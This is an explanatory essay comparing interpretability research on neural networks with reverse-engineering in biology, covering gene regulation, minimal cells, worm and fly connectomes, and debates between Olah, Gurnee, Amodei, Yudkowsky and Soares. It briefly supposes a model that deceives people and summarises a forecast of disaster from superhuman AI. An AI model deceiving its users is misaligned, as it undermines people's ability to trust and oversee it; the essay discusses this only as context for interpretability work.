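# Reverse-engineering neural networks and reverse-engineering biology: how far the comparison holds

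## Trained networks, living systems and what it means to reverse-engineer them

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing system works without having its design. Engineers do it to old software, malicious programs and unfamiliar chips. Scientists now attempt something similar with artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and with living things, from bacteria to human brains. No engineer designed either kind of system part by part. Anyone with access to a network can read the numbers inside it, and a laboratory can read an organism's DNA letter by letter, but neither readout explains how the system works.

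Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from what happens inside it. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to translate a network's computations into procedures a person can follow. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace its inspiration to neuroscience and systems biology, the study of how a cell's many parts act together. How far researchers can borrow from these fields depends on how networks and organisms come to be.

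### How training makes a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The units in each layer are called neurons, though each only does a small calculation. In a common design, a neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a fixed number, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by −2. Inputs of 6 and 1 give 3 − 2 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it outputs 0.

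The multipliers, 0.5 and −2, are weights, also known as parameters. The outputs, 1 and 0, are activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes new activations for each input. A large language model, the kind of network that handles text, can have billions or even trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

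People write the training procedure and the architecture, which fixes how many layers there are, what feeds into what and which arithmetic each unit does. They do not choose the weights, because nobody knows how to choose good ones in advance. Training starts from random values. The network receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct word more likely. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the size of the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error would grow if *w* grew, and *η* is a small step size. The classic version of this algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, and a language model goes through trillions of these adjustments.

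The people who build a network know exactly what they asked for but very little about the network that training produced. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher, told Quanta Magazine that the job is like growing a tomato plant, in that the gardener waters and weeds without knowing how the plant works. With ordinary software, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, so a reverse engineer who has only the instructions can at least try to recover something like the code. No person wrote down the procedure that a trained network follows. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that there was "never anything like source code in the middle".

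### From gene to organism

An organism's genome is its complete DNA sequence. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can use to make a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Humans have around 20,000 genes, which take up barely 2% of the sequence, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* explains. An enzyme first copies the gene into a related molecule, messenger RNA, and other molecular machinery then builds the protein from that copy. The rule that links DNA letters to the building blocks of a protein is regular, and biologists worked it out in the 1960s.

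That rule determines what a gene makes, but not when, where or how much. Muscle and skin cells in one body carry the same genome and differ because different genes are active in them. Transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and promote or block the copying of particular genes, control much of this activity. They are themselves the products of genes, so genes in effect switch one another on and off.

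A textbook example of gene regulation is the *lac* operon, a group of genes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes its switch as a logical rule, in which the cell copies these genes only when glucose is absent and lactose is present. Without glucose, an activator protein binds to the DNA, and lactose disables a repressor protein that would otherwise block the copying. Mitchell and Cheney warn that this example is unusually clean, since its genes are either silent or running at full rate, while most genes are active by degrees and fluctuate at random. Control is much more complicated in human cells, where transcription factors gather in groups at stretches of DNA called enhancers, which may lie millions of letters from the gene they affect. One enhancer can influence several genes, one gene can depend on many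 enhancers, and the same transcription factor may activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another.

This is one reason why reading a genome does not tell anyone what the organism does. The other is that much of what shapes an organism is not in the sequence. Mitchell and Cheney find each of the familiar metaphors for the genome inadequate. A blueprint has parts that match the parts of the building, but no stretch of DNA matches an elbow. A computer program implies explicit steps in a fixed order, which nobody has found in the genome. A recipe comes closer, because it relies on the chemistry of baking without describing it. Development similarly relies on how proteins fold, how cells adhere and how membranes stretch. DNA encodes none of this physics and only constrains its outcome.

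### What reverse engineering involves

*Reverse engineering*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, defines the term as identifying a system's components and how they relate, then describing the system in another form or at a more abstract level. The work has three phases: gathering data, building a model from it and checking the model against the system's behavior. *Un-building blocks*, a study of how people reverse-engineer things, restricts the term to human-made systems and lists the questions people try to answer, including what a system is for, how it fulfills that purpose and how it was made.

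An organism is not human-made, and a network is human-made only in the sense that people set up the process that produced it, so it is unclear whether "reverse-engineering" fits either. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette remarks that nobody would describe astronomy as reverse-engineering the planets. The phrase implies that the parts work together to achieve some function, and planets have none. An organism's parts do work together, to keep it alive and reproducing, and a trained network has at least the task that people trained it on. But Brette also sees a limit to applying the term to organisms. An engineered device has a fixed structure, and understanding that structure means understanding the device, whereas a living thing keeps rebuilding its own structure, and connections between nerve cells can change within an hour. A network resembles the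 device in this respect, because its weights stay the same unless someone trains it further.

Reverse-engineering a network or an organism usually begins with a list of its parts and the rules they follow. Researchers then look for the units that carry out a function, which may not be the parts on the list. They record activity and disable parts to see what changes. Because a method can give a tidy but wrong answer, they also need to test it on systems they already understand. They then ask what the system's origin in design, evolution or training implies about whether its inner workings will make sense. This question hardly arises for a pocket calculator, because somebody put in every component for a reason. Finally, they use what they have learned to predict the system's behaviour, repair it or monitor it for problems.

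Both fields still use David Marr's answer to the question of when a system has been fully reverse-engineered. Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, argues in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of a 1982 book, that a device that processes information needs explaining at three levels. His everyday example is a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, splitting the goods into piles and paying for each separately should not affect it either, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the total unchanged. Together, these expectations define addition. The middle level is the procedure, including how it represents numbers. A register might use decimal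 digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying, or it might use binary. The bottom level is the material, such as wires and transistors. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same procedure as the register in a different material.

Marr's levels constrain one another only loosely, so a complete account of one can leave the others unexplained. A technician could trace every wire in a cash register without learning what a bill is. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He argued that feathers make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics.

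*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to networks. Weights and neurons belong to the bottom level, which researchers can read in full. Researchers also know something about the top level, because people wrote the training objective. A system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, fits this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Researchers know least about the middle level, the procedure. Knowledge of the top level is also more limited than it looks, since "predict the next word" explains how a model does arithmetic about as well as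 "survive and reproduce" explains how a liver works.

### Weights as DNA, network as cell, network as brain

People who compare networks with biology often make several comparisons at once without separating them. Within a few paragraphs, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to an organism shaped by evolution, the units inside it to cells, and a map of how those units interact to a wiring diagram of the brain. It also cautions readers not to take the comparison with cells too literally. Olah (2021) gives a more careful list in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, labeling what corresponds to what in each entry and warning that the analogies are speculative. Three of these correspondences matter most.

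The first comparison treats a network's weights as its DNA. Both are long, stable records produced by a blind process of many small changes. Both can also be used in many places at once. Some image networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, much as the cells in a body carry the same genome.

In the second, the network is a cell or a whole organism. Olah likens researchers who open up a network to the first anatomists, and also compares the network to the web of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell. Mitchell and Cheney, starting from biology, make the same comparison. They treat genes as the nodes of a network whose connection weights depend on how strongly each regulating protein binds to each site. In their account, evolution trains this network. They limit the parallel because a new organism inherits what its lineage has already learned, while a new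 neural network usually starts from random weights.

In the third comparison, the network corresponds to a brain, its weights to the strengths of connections between nerve cells, and its activations to the cells' firing. Olah was sceptical of this comparison for years, but came to accept it after repeatedly finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

The first and third cannot both hold in the same argument, because a genome and a brain's wiring are very different objects. A human brain has 86 billion nerve cells, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), and Marr put the number of connections at about 10,000 times the number of cells, which makes nearly 10^15. Naming the target of one connection in a four-letter alphabet takes about 18 letters, since 4^18 is roughly 69 billion. A full list would therefore need some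 1.5 × 10^16 letters, about five million times as many as the human genome has. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, and concludes that the genome must be a compressed code, which development unpacks into wiring. On that account, a network's weights correspond to the wiring, and most networks have nothing that corresponds to the genome.

A researcher who has every weight of a language model can reach opposite conclusions about how much of the work of understanding it is done, depending on the biological comparison. If the weights are like DNA, the outlook is poor, because biologists are still working out how cells use the human genome, though the Human Genome Project had sequenced nearly all of it by 2003. If the network is like a cell, the researcher has the equivalent of something biologists lack, a complete table of how strongly every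 regulator acts on every gene. If the network is like a brain, the researcher is even better placed. Quanta Magazine compares this position to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron.

The DNA comparison is misleading on this question. A weight acts directly every time its part of the network runs. Olah writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that "each parameter describes how previous activations affect later activations," and everything between a weight and the output is more arithmetic of the same kind, which a researcher can rerun and inspect at any point. A letter of DNA may alter a protein, or the place where a protein binds, but its effect on the animal also depends on folding, neighbouring cells and months or years of growth, so the sequence alone leaves out necessary information. The weights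 and architecture are enough to reproduce everything a network does with a given input, but a researcher who has them may still not understand the network, just as a technician can trace every wire in a cash register without understanding how it works.

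## Arguments from biology about neural networks, and how to check one

Optimists and pessimists about interpretability often start from the same comparison, that training a network is like growing a plant. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), as Wattenberg does with the tomato. Amodei believes researchers have a real chance of learning to see inside such systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also use the comparison, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), and their book has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". They expect superhuman AI to end in disaster by default, and they doubt that interpretability can catch up in time.

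If training resembles growing, the people who train a network know little about the result at first, but they may still learn quickly. This kind of ignorance isn't limited to living things. Amodei's examples of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail include snowflakes and economies as well as brains. Each side therefore has to add a further claim about biology to base a forecast on the idea that networks are grown.

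### The case for hope

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven language models for neurons that track recognisable properties of a text, such as whether it is Python code. In an appendix, they explain why they think people could one day understand an entire network.

Gurnee and colleagues begin with the objection that nothing in training rewards a network for being understandable. They reply that natural selection does not reward organisms for that either, yet biologists have learned to recognise patterns that recur across living things. These patterns arise because organisms have limited energy and space and must build their machinery from DNA, RNA and proteins. Networks also have limits, including how many weights they have, how large those weights can grow and what their architecture can compute, so Gurnee and colleagues expect recurring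 patterns there as well.

Their second argument is historical. They admit that most detailed work had covered small networks while the leading models grew much faster, and that some methods that scaled up gave misleading results. But the pioneers of molecular biology, genetics and neuroscience faced systems that must have looked just as incomprehensible. They founded disciplines whose researchers now know enough to intervene in living systems and partly control them, rather than declaring cells or brains uninterpretable.

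This history shows that people can still come to understand a system that confuses them at first. It is weaker support for Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that people can *fully* interpret a network. Biologists have not fully reverse-engineered any organism, not even a bacterium. Biology was also chosen as the example in hindsight, because it is one of the sciences that succeeded. Economists have studied economies for about as long as biologists have studied cells, but they have gained less control over what they study.

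Gurnee and colleagues also think that interpreting networks will take about as much effort as interpreting organisms, which has occupied whole disciplines for generations. Better access might shorten the work, because a researcher can run almost any experiment on a network quickly and cheaply, and can measure everything inside it exactly. The argument most needs evidence on how much time this saves.

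Amodei is also hopeful about the timing, but only slightly. In 2025 he wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, much as an MRI scan does in a patient. But he also thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability could do this.

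### Olah's list of analogies

Gurnee and colleagues compare the histories of two fields, while Olah's 2021 note compares networks with living things part by part. Olah thinks comparisons with physics encourage researchers to look for broad laws, and comparisons with biology encourage them to look closely at internal structure. The main comparisons from the note are below, with the limits Olah places on them.

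| In biology | In neural networks | Limit that Olah names |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies with repeated segments or mirror symmetry | The same weights at work in several places | People usually design the repetition in a network, while evolution found it |
| Brains | Networks | Interpretability researchers have all the weights |
| Tissues and organs | Layers with distinctive weight patterns, and parts that specialise in a task | The work is still descriptive, like early anatomy |
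| Motifs, small wiring patterns that recur among genes that control one another | Wiring patterns that recur among neurons | Standard methods for studying motifs assume few connections, and networks have many |
| Pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects | Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things | None, but Olah says only that there are "possibly" lessons in it |
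| Evolvability, or how readily a species evolves | Metalearning, or learning how to learn | Metalearning seems to cover much more |
| Adaptation within a lifetime, as in the immune system | Picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt | The likeness is very rough |
| Convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins both evolved echolocation | The same features appearing in separately trained networks | The biological cases are mostly abilities, while the network cases are internal parts |
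| Competition between genes, or between species | Competition between features during training | Olah has low confidence in the example given |

Some motifs, or recurring patterns, have already helped researchers understand neural networks. In the first layers of image networks, for example, many neurons detect the same feature at different angles, so a researcher who understands one largely understands the rest. Olah estimates that recognising this motif can make such circuits up to 50 times simpler.

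Olah also notes that larger networks sometimes have several specialised features where smaller ones have a single general one. This ought to have a counterpart in biology but does not seem to. It is a little like an ancestral species splitting into descendants, except that a family tree leaves out the role of size. It is also a little like a duplicated gene whose two copies diverge, but a network's features split without any duplication event. Olah considers a third comparison, that bigger ecosystems hold more specialised species, but doubts that this is true.

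Olah admits to relying on popular books for the evolution entries, and might not stand by all of the note after more thought. The entries are also inconsistent with each other. Genes correspond to neurons in the entry on pleiotropy and to features in the one on competition, while DNA corresponds to the weights in the entry on body segments. This does no harm in a list of ideas to try, but an argument that combines facts about genes from entries that map them differently is no longer about the same part of the network.

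### How "biology" became the name for it

Four years later, Anthropic researchers titled a paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey and colleagues chose the word "biology" because they think their difficulties resemble those of biologists. Evolution produces intricate organisms from simple basic principles, much as a fairly simple training algorithm written by people produces a network with very complicated mechanisms.

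The word "biology" also describes how Lindsey and colleagues work. They compare their tools to the microscope, which let people see cells before anyone had a theory of them. They trace individual cases, such as how a model picks a rhyme, and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that the whole model works that way. They think their field is still looking for the right concepts, and they point out that careful description came before many of biology's theories.

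By January 2026 the comparison had reached the general press. MIT Technology Review ran an article about researchers who study language models as if they were living things, and other outlets picked it up. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* quotes Joshua Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the 2025 paper, who calls the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* presents the approach as a response to the models' size.

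Batson was describing a method, while the headlines come closer to describing the thing under study. The difference matters because a scientist can use a biologist's methods on something that shares few of an organism's properties. Some of the newer comparisons are also looser than Olah's. Futurism likens a sparse autoencoder to an organoid, a miniature organ that biologists grow in a dish. But an organoid consists of living cells of the kind that biologists want to study, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few features, and its output only approximates those activations. So a result from the autoencoder needs checking on the original network.

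The methods carry over in at least one important respect. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that biologists and interpretability researchers test causes in the same way. One thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. Biologists apply this test when they remove a gene or block a receptor, and interpretability researchers can apply it to a group of neurons. Millière and Buckner acknowledge major differences between brains and networks, but the test does not depend on those differences and would also work on a clock.

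### "The biochemists of AI"

Yudkowsky and Soares use biology to show how far interpretability has to go. On their book's website, they answer the question *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* with "No" and call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI". Like biochemists, these researchers take apart a hugely complex system that came without documentation and that no human designed.

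Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their standard of real understanding. They say its engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number inside it and predicted with some confidence what changing a number would do. A biochemist, by contrast, is more likely to know that a certain protein "may be implicated" in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares put interpretability at less than a thousandth of the Deep Blue level, but say they did not calculate the figure.

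They illustrate the gap with a demonstration from late 2024 by Transluce, an independent research lab. Language models at the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The Transluce researchers took a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, recorded which texts activated each of its internal positions most strongly, and had another AI summarise the results in English. When the model got the question wrong, some of the most active positions had summaries about dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. In a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that anyone could easily have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program. From the summaries, the researchers learned what each position was associated with, as in the Parkinson's example, but not everything it did.

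The standard Deep Blue illustrates is clear but very high. Biologists do not meet it for any organism, yet they still make vaccines. Whether interpretability has to meet it depends on the goal. Fixing one wrong answer took much less, but guaranteeing that a model will never deceive anyone might take something close to it.

Biologists cannot read out the position of every atom in a cell, and neuroscientists cannot record every firing of every neuron. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent for a neural network, yet Yudkowsky and Soares think these researchers know less about AIs than biologists know about organs or neuroscientists know about brains. One reason they give is that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and have had far more money. The other is that interpretability is probably hard.

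The first reason makes it hard to tell how much weight the second deserves. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. A field that small and young would trail biology even if networks were fairly easy to understand, so the comparison gives no reason to think networks are harder to understand than organisms. It does show that complete access did not make networks easy enough for a small field to understand within about a decade. Hopeful readers should take this seriously, because they count on access to speed up progress.

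Yudkowsky and Soares are less pessimistic about interpretability than their comparison might suggest. They once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it and would do so again. Another answer on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes intelligence as "probably" understandable in principle. So their main disagreement with Gurnee and colleagues is about time. They add that time is a bigger problem for interpretability than for biology, because each new generation of AI is usually much more complex than the last, while anatomists have had the same human body to study for centuries.

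### How to check an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that people widely accept analogies as aids to discovery, which is how Olah uses them. If such an analogy fails, a researcher has lost some time. An analogy meant to show whether people will understand neural networks has to meet a higher standard, and philosophers still disagree about exactly what that standard is.

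The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science singles out the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 book on analogies in science as an important early work. Hesse sorted the properties of two things being compared into three groups: those they share (the positive analogy), those on which they differ (the negative analogy), and those nobody has settled yet (the neutral analogy). To argue by analogy is to claim that a property in the neutral group belongs in the positive one.

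The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle a nucleus in fixed orbits. The model worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron. That left open whether it would also work for larger atoms, and it did not, because they have more than one electron.

Counting similarities would not have caught this, and it also allows absurd conclusions. For example, brains and neural networks both consist of many connected units, learn from examples and recognise faces, so one could conclude that networks need sleep because brains do. But none of these shared properties is what makes brains need sleep. Hesse therefore looked at how properties depend on one another within each thing, as well as at which ones match. An argument by analogy is only as good as the link, in the more familiar thing, between the shared properties and the property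 in the conclusion. The argument fails if the two things differ in a property that the link depends on.

For arguments about networks and organisms, this comes down to four questions:

1. **What is matched with what?** Weights might stand for DNA or for connections in a brain. Gurnee and colleagues, and Yudkowsky and Soares when they discuss access, match two fields of research and not two objects at all.
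2. **Which shared property does the conclusion need?** The hopeful argument needs networks to contain regularities that people can find. It is not enough that networks and cells are both complicated.
3. **Which known difference bears on that property?** That cells are wet and networks are not probably has no bearing on whether people can find regularities. That researchers can rerun a network exactly does.
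4. **Which way does the difference push?** A difference can strengthen an argument. Better access makes the hopeful case stronger than the history of biology alone would make it, while the rapid replacement of models makes it weaker.

### "The genome has been read and is still not understood"

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare weights with DNA. In AI Frontiers' paraphrase, biologists can link some genes to particular traits, but they would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person would behave in a wide range of conditions. AI engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make the blunter argument that reading the weights will not help because the genome has been read and is still not understood.

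This argument compares a network's weights to a DNA sequence. Biologists have read the genome, but it is only partly true that they still don't understand it. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist, told Quanta Magazine that it is "embarrassing" how little biologists know about enhancers. There are hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, and biologists have not found them all and often cannot tell which genes an enhancer controls. But Bickmore also thinks biologists now have "a handle on" how the genome works, and she expects AI models trained on DNA sequences to be useful, within limits. This supports the claim that reading the genome has not been enough to understand it, but not the much stronger claim that reading it has not helped.

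The conclusion also depends on neural networks sharing whatever property has kept the genome hard to understand. That property is unstated, and there are at least two candidates.

One argument from biology is that a genome sequence leaves out information, including the physics of development, the chemical marks attached to the DNA, the organism's diet and the microbes it carries. The biologist Adrian Woolfson argues that models trained on genomes will therefore never predict every effect of a mutation.

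The other candidate is tangled logic, such as transcription factors whose effect depends on the cell type. A biologist with all the missing information would still have to make sense of this logic.

Genomes and weights differ most in how much information they lack, since a network's weights and architecture determine what it does with a given input. A chatbot that searches the web does take input from the outside world, and its developers often add some randomness to the choice of each word. But researchers can save the input, fix the randomness and run the whole process again, which they can't do with a person's childhood. The weights also don't record how training produced them, so a researcher who wants to know why a network learned a behavior may need the training data too.

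Neural networks do share the tangled logic of biological systems. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model. He suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, with most neurons taking part in many unrelated ones. Millière and Buckner add that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not explain why it behaves as it does in a particular situation.

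The known difference weakens the argument, but how much depends on why the genome has been so hard to understand. If the main problem is tangled logic, the genome gives us reason to expect similar trouble with networks, but a much weaker reason if the main problem is missing information. The argument most needs evidence on this premise, and that evidence is hard to get. Bacteria can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because biologists know much more about how bacterial genes are controlled, but the logic of that control is also simpler.

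Networks themselves provide better evidence than the genome does. Developers have every weight of their own models, yet If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies reports that in 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still thought it "quite accurate" that people do not understand how neural networks work. This shows that reading the weights is not sufficient for understanding a network. The stronger claim, that reading them will not *help*, is false. Because the Transluce researchers had Llama's weights, they could record and suppress activations inside it, which corrected the model's answer.

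The word "still" adds another premise, that progress on networks will be about as slow as progress on the genome, which more than two decades of work since the Human Genome Project have not explained. Someone would need to show this before using the genome to forecast progress on networks. An experiment on a network can take minutes where one on a mouse takes months, which suggests faster progress. But larger models replace the leading AI models every few months, which could slow progress in a way that mouse researchers don't face. A forecast would need measurements of how fast researchers are coming to understand networks and how fast the networks are changing, and the history of the genome provides neither.

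## Listing the parts and the rules they follow

Reverse-engineering an unfamiliar machine usually starts with listing its parts and working out how each one affects its neighbours. For a neural network, this step is finished before the research begins, because the developers have a file with every weight, and the program that runs the network contains every rule for using them. Biologists have nothing like this for any organism. They can read whole genomes, and they have mapped the connections between nerve cells in a few small animals, but they are still missing both parts and rules.

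### The cell with the fewest genes

The list of parts should be easiest to complete for the simplest organism. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with only 473 genes. They began with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a goat parasite whose genome was already small, and disrupted its genes at random to see which ones it could live without. They then designed a genome that left most of those out, built it chemically and put it into a cell of a related species. The new cells divide about every three hours, compared with every hour for the natural bacterium.

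The researchers had built this genome themselves and knew that the cell needed almost every gene in it, but they could not say exactly what 149 of the genes did. According to Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, they could name a general type of function for 84 of them, such as the kind of chemical reaction a protein speeds up, but had no idea what the other 65 or so did. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, counted 79 genes of unknown function, so deciding whether a gene's function is vaguely known or unknown is a matter of judgement.

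The number of genes with no known function has since fallen. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) took an engineer's approach, considering which functions a cell needs and looking for genes that could provide them. Biologists have now assigned likely functions to several dozen of the mystery genes, some of which seem to neutralise toxic by-products or remove damaged proteins. Mushegian and colleagues compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 proteins that still had no useful description with those of known proteins. They suggested functions for 16, leaving 40, but these suggestions still need laboratory tests. The team estimates that about 15% of the cell's genes have no known function, roughly half the share in 2016.

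Some of the new suggestions are themselves puzzling. One protein the cell needs to survive resembles a toxin from bacterial immune systems, but all four amino acids that make the toxin work have changed. Mushegian and colleagues don't know why a bacterium growing alone in a rich broth would need a disabled toxin.

### Genes of unknown function in familiar organisms

JCVI-syn3.0 is only ten years old, but *E. coli* is perhaps the best-studied organism there is. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) combined four databases and found that 1,600 of its 4,623 genes lacked experimental evidence of function. The databases had no information at all on 111 of these. The standard was fairly strict, since the evidence had to show how a gene affects the cell, and not only that the cell cannot divide without it.

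Five years later, Moore, Caspi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli*, counted 738 uncharacterised genes, or 15.5%. The drop overstates the progress, because much of it came from a new middle category, "partially characterized", which took in about half of the earlier genes. In fission yeast, too, 616 of 5,058 protein-coding genes had no known role even in broad terms in December 2025, according to *PomBase in 2026*, a report from the yeast's main database.

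Researchers can see exactly what every neuron in a neural network does with its inputs, but they usually don't know what the neuron contributes to the network's behaviour. By the standard that Ghatak and colleagues set for genes, nearly every neuron in a large language model would therefore count as uncharacterised. A network's parts list is complete only in the sense that it gives each part's immediate effect, which biologists don't know for many genes.

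### Parts without a fixed form

A full account of every gene would still leave some parts off the list, because one gene can yield several proteins. Before a human cell builds a protein, it cuts up the messenger RNA copy of the gene and joins some of the pieces, and different types of cell can join different pieces. According to Quanta Magazine, one version of a transcription factor may switch genes on while another version from the same gene switches them off.

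Some proteins also lack a fixed shape, which biologists long used to explain what a protein does. Many proteins have disordered regions that keep moving and may take a definite form only when they touch another molecule. This is a small complication in the minimal cell, where Mushegian and colleagues found that 85% of the proteins are almost free of predicted disorder and that the mystery proteins are not much more disordered than the rest. Disorder is far more common in human proteins, including the transcription factors that control genes. A weight in a network, by contrast, stays the same whatever the neurons around it are doing.

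Even the rules for well-known parts are incomplete. The *lac* operon, the textbook switch that lets *E. coli* digest lactose, detects the absence of glucose indirectly, by responding to a chemical that builds up when glucose stops entering the cell. The 2019 essay *Is biology too complex to ever understand?* makes this point and calls the textbook account "woefully incomplete" after six decades of research.

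### One wiring diagram, two behaviours

Missing rules matter even when the list of parts and connections is right. Suppose biologists have found that a protein R represses a certain gene. On a diagram, this is a single line from R to the gene. A common formula for the gene's output, as a fraction of its maximum, is

1 / (1 + (R/K)^*n*)

Here R is the amount of the protein, K is the amount that halves the output, and *n* is how sharply the gene responds. A high *n* often means several copies of the protein must act together. Suppose R is twice K. If *n* = 1, the output is 1/(1 + 2), or a third of the maximum. If *n* = 4, it is 1/(1 + 16), or a seventeenth. The gene with *n* = 1 is still fairly active and the one with *n* = 4 is almost off, even though their diagrams are identical.

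The difference is greater when two genes repress each other. Suppose each protein settles at 2K when its gene runs at full output, and at proportionally less when the gene runs slower. If *n* = 1, both proteins end up at K, since each gene then runs at half its maximum. If *n* = 4, that balance is unstable, and a small disturbance grows until one protein is close to 2K and the other is at about 0.12K. Which protein wins depends on where the cell started, so a cell with *n* = 4 can store a memory of a past event, while a cell with *n* = 1 cannot. Biologists must measure K and *n* to know which kind of cell they have, and they have not done this for most genes.

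### The worm

The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is the usual example of a fully mapped nervous system. It has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published its connectome, a complete wiring diagram. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes how researchers spent a decade tracing the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. Forty years after the diagram was published, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from it. This failure with 302 neurons doesn't necessarily mean that trying to understand a language model with billions of weights is hopeless.

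But the worm's diagram never fully specified its nervous system. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reported in 2011 that the original map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and that earlier attempts to fill it had assumed a few neurons were typical of the rest. The map also shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

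*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects directly by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not travel as models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, a draft map of one such "wireless" system, shows a dense network whose hubs include several neurons that biologists had hardly studied.

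So the worm is weak evidence about neural networks. Biologists have failed to explain its behaviour from a wiring diagram that shows neither the strengths nor the signs of the connections, and a neural network's weights give both. The failure is also only partial. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a December 2025 model that reproduces the activity of a core group of neurons behind forward and backward crawling, including the worm's bias towards going forward.

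### The fly

Biologists now have wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's whole central nervous system, one from a female and one from a male. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that a fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and 20,000 in its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. The diagrams give the number of synapses, or contact points, between each pair of neurons, but Kyllmann and Keesey warn that this is only a rough guide to the strength of the connection. Software predicts which chemical each neuron releases from microscope images, and is sometimes wrong. Even a correct prediction may not show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to, because glutamate can do either in flies.

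Researchers who simulate the fly have to fill these gaps with assumptions. In the usual model, each neuron adds up incoming pulses, slowly loses the charge it has gathered, and fires when the charge crosses a threshold. Every neuron gets the same settings, and the strength of a connection is the number of synapses times a constant.

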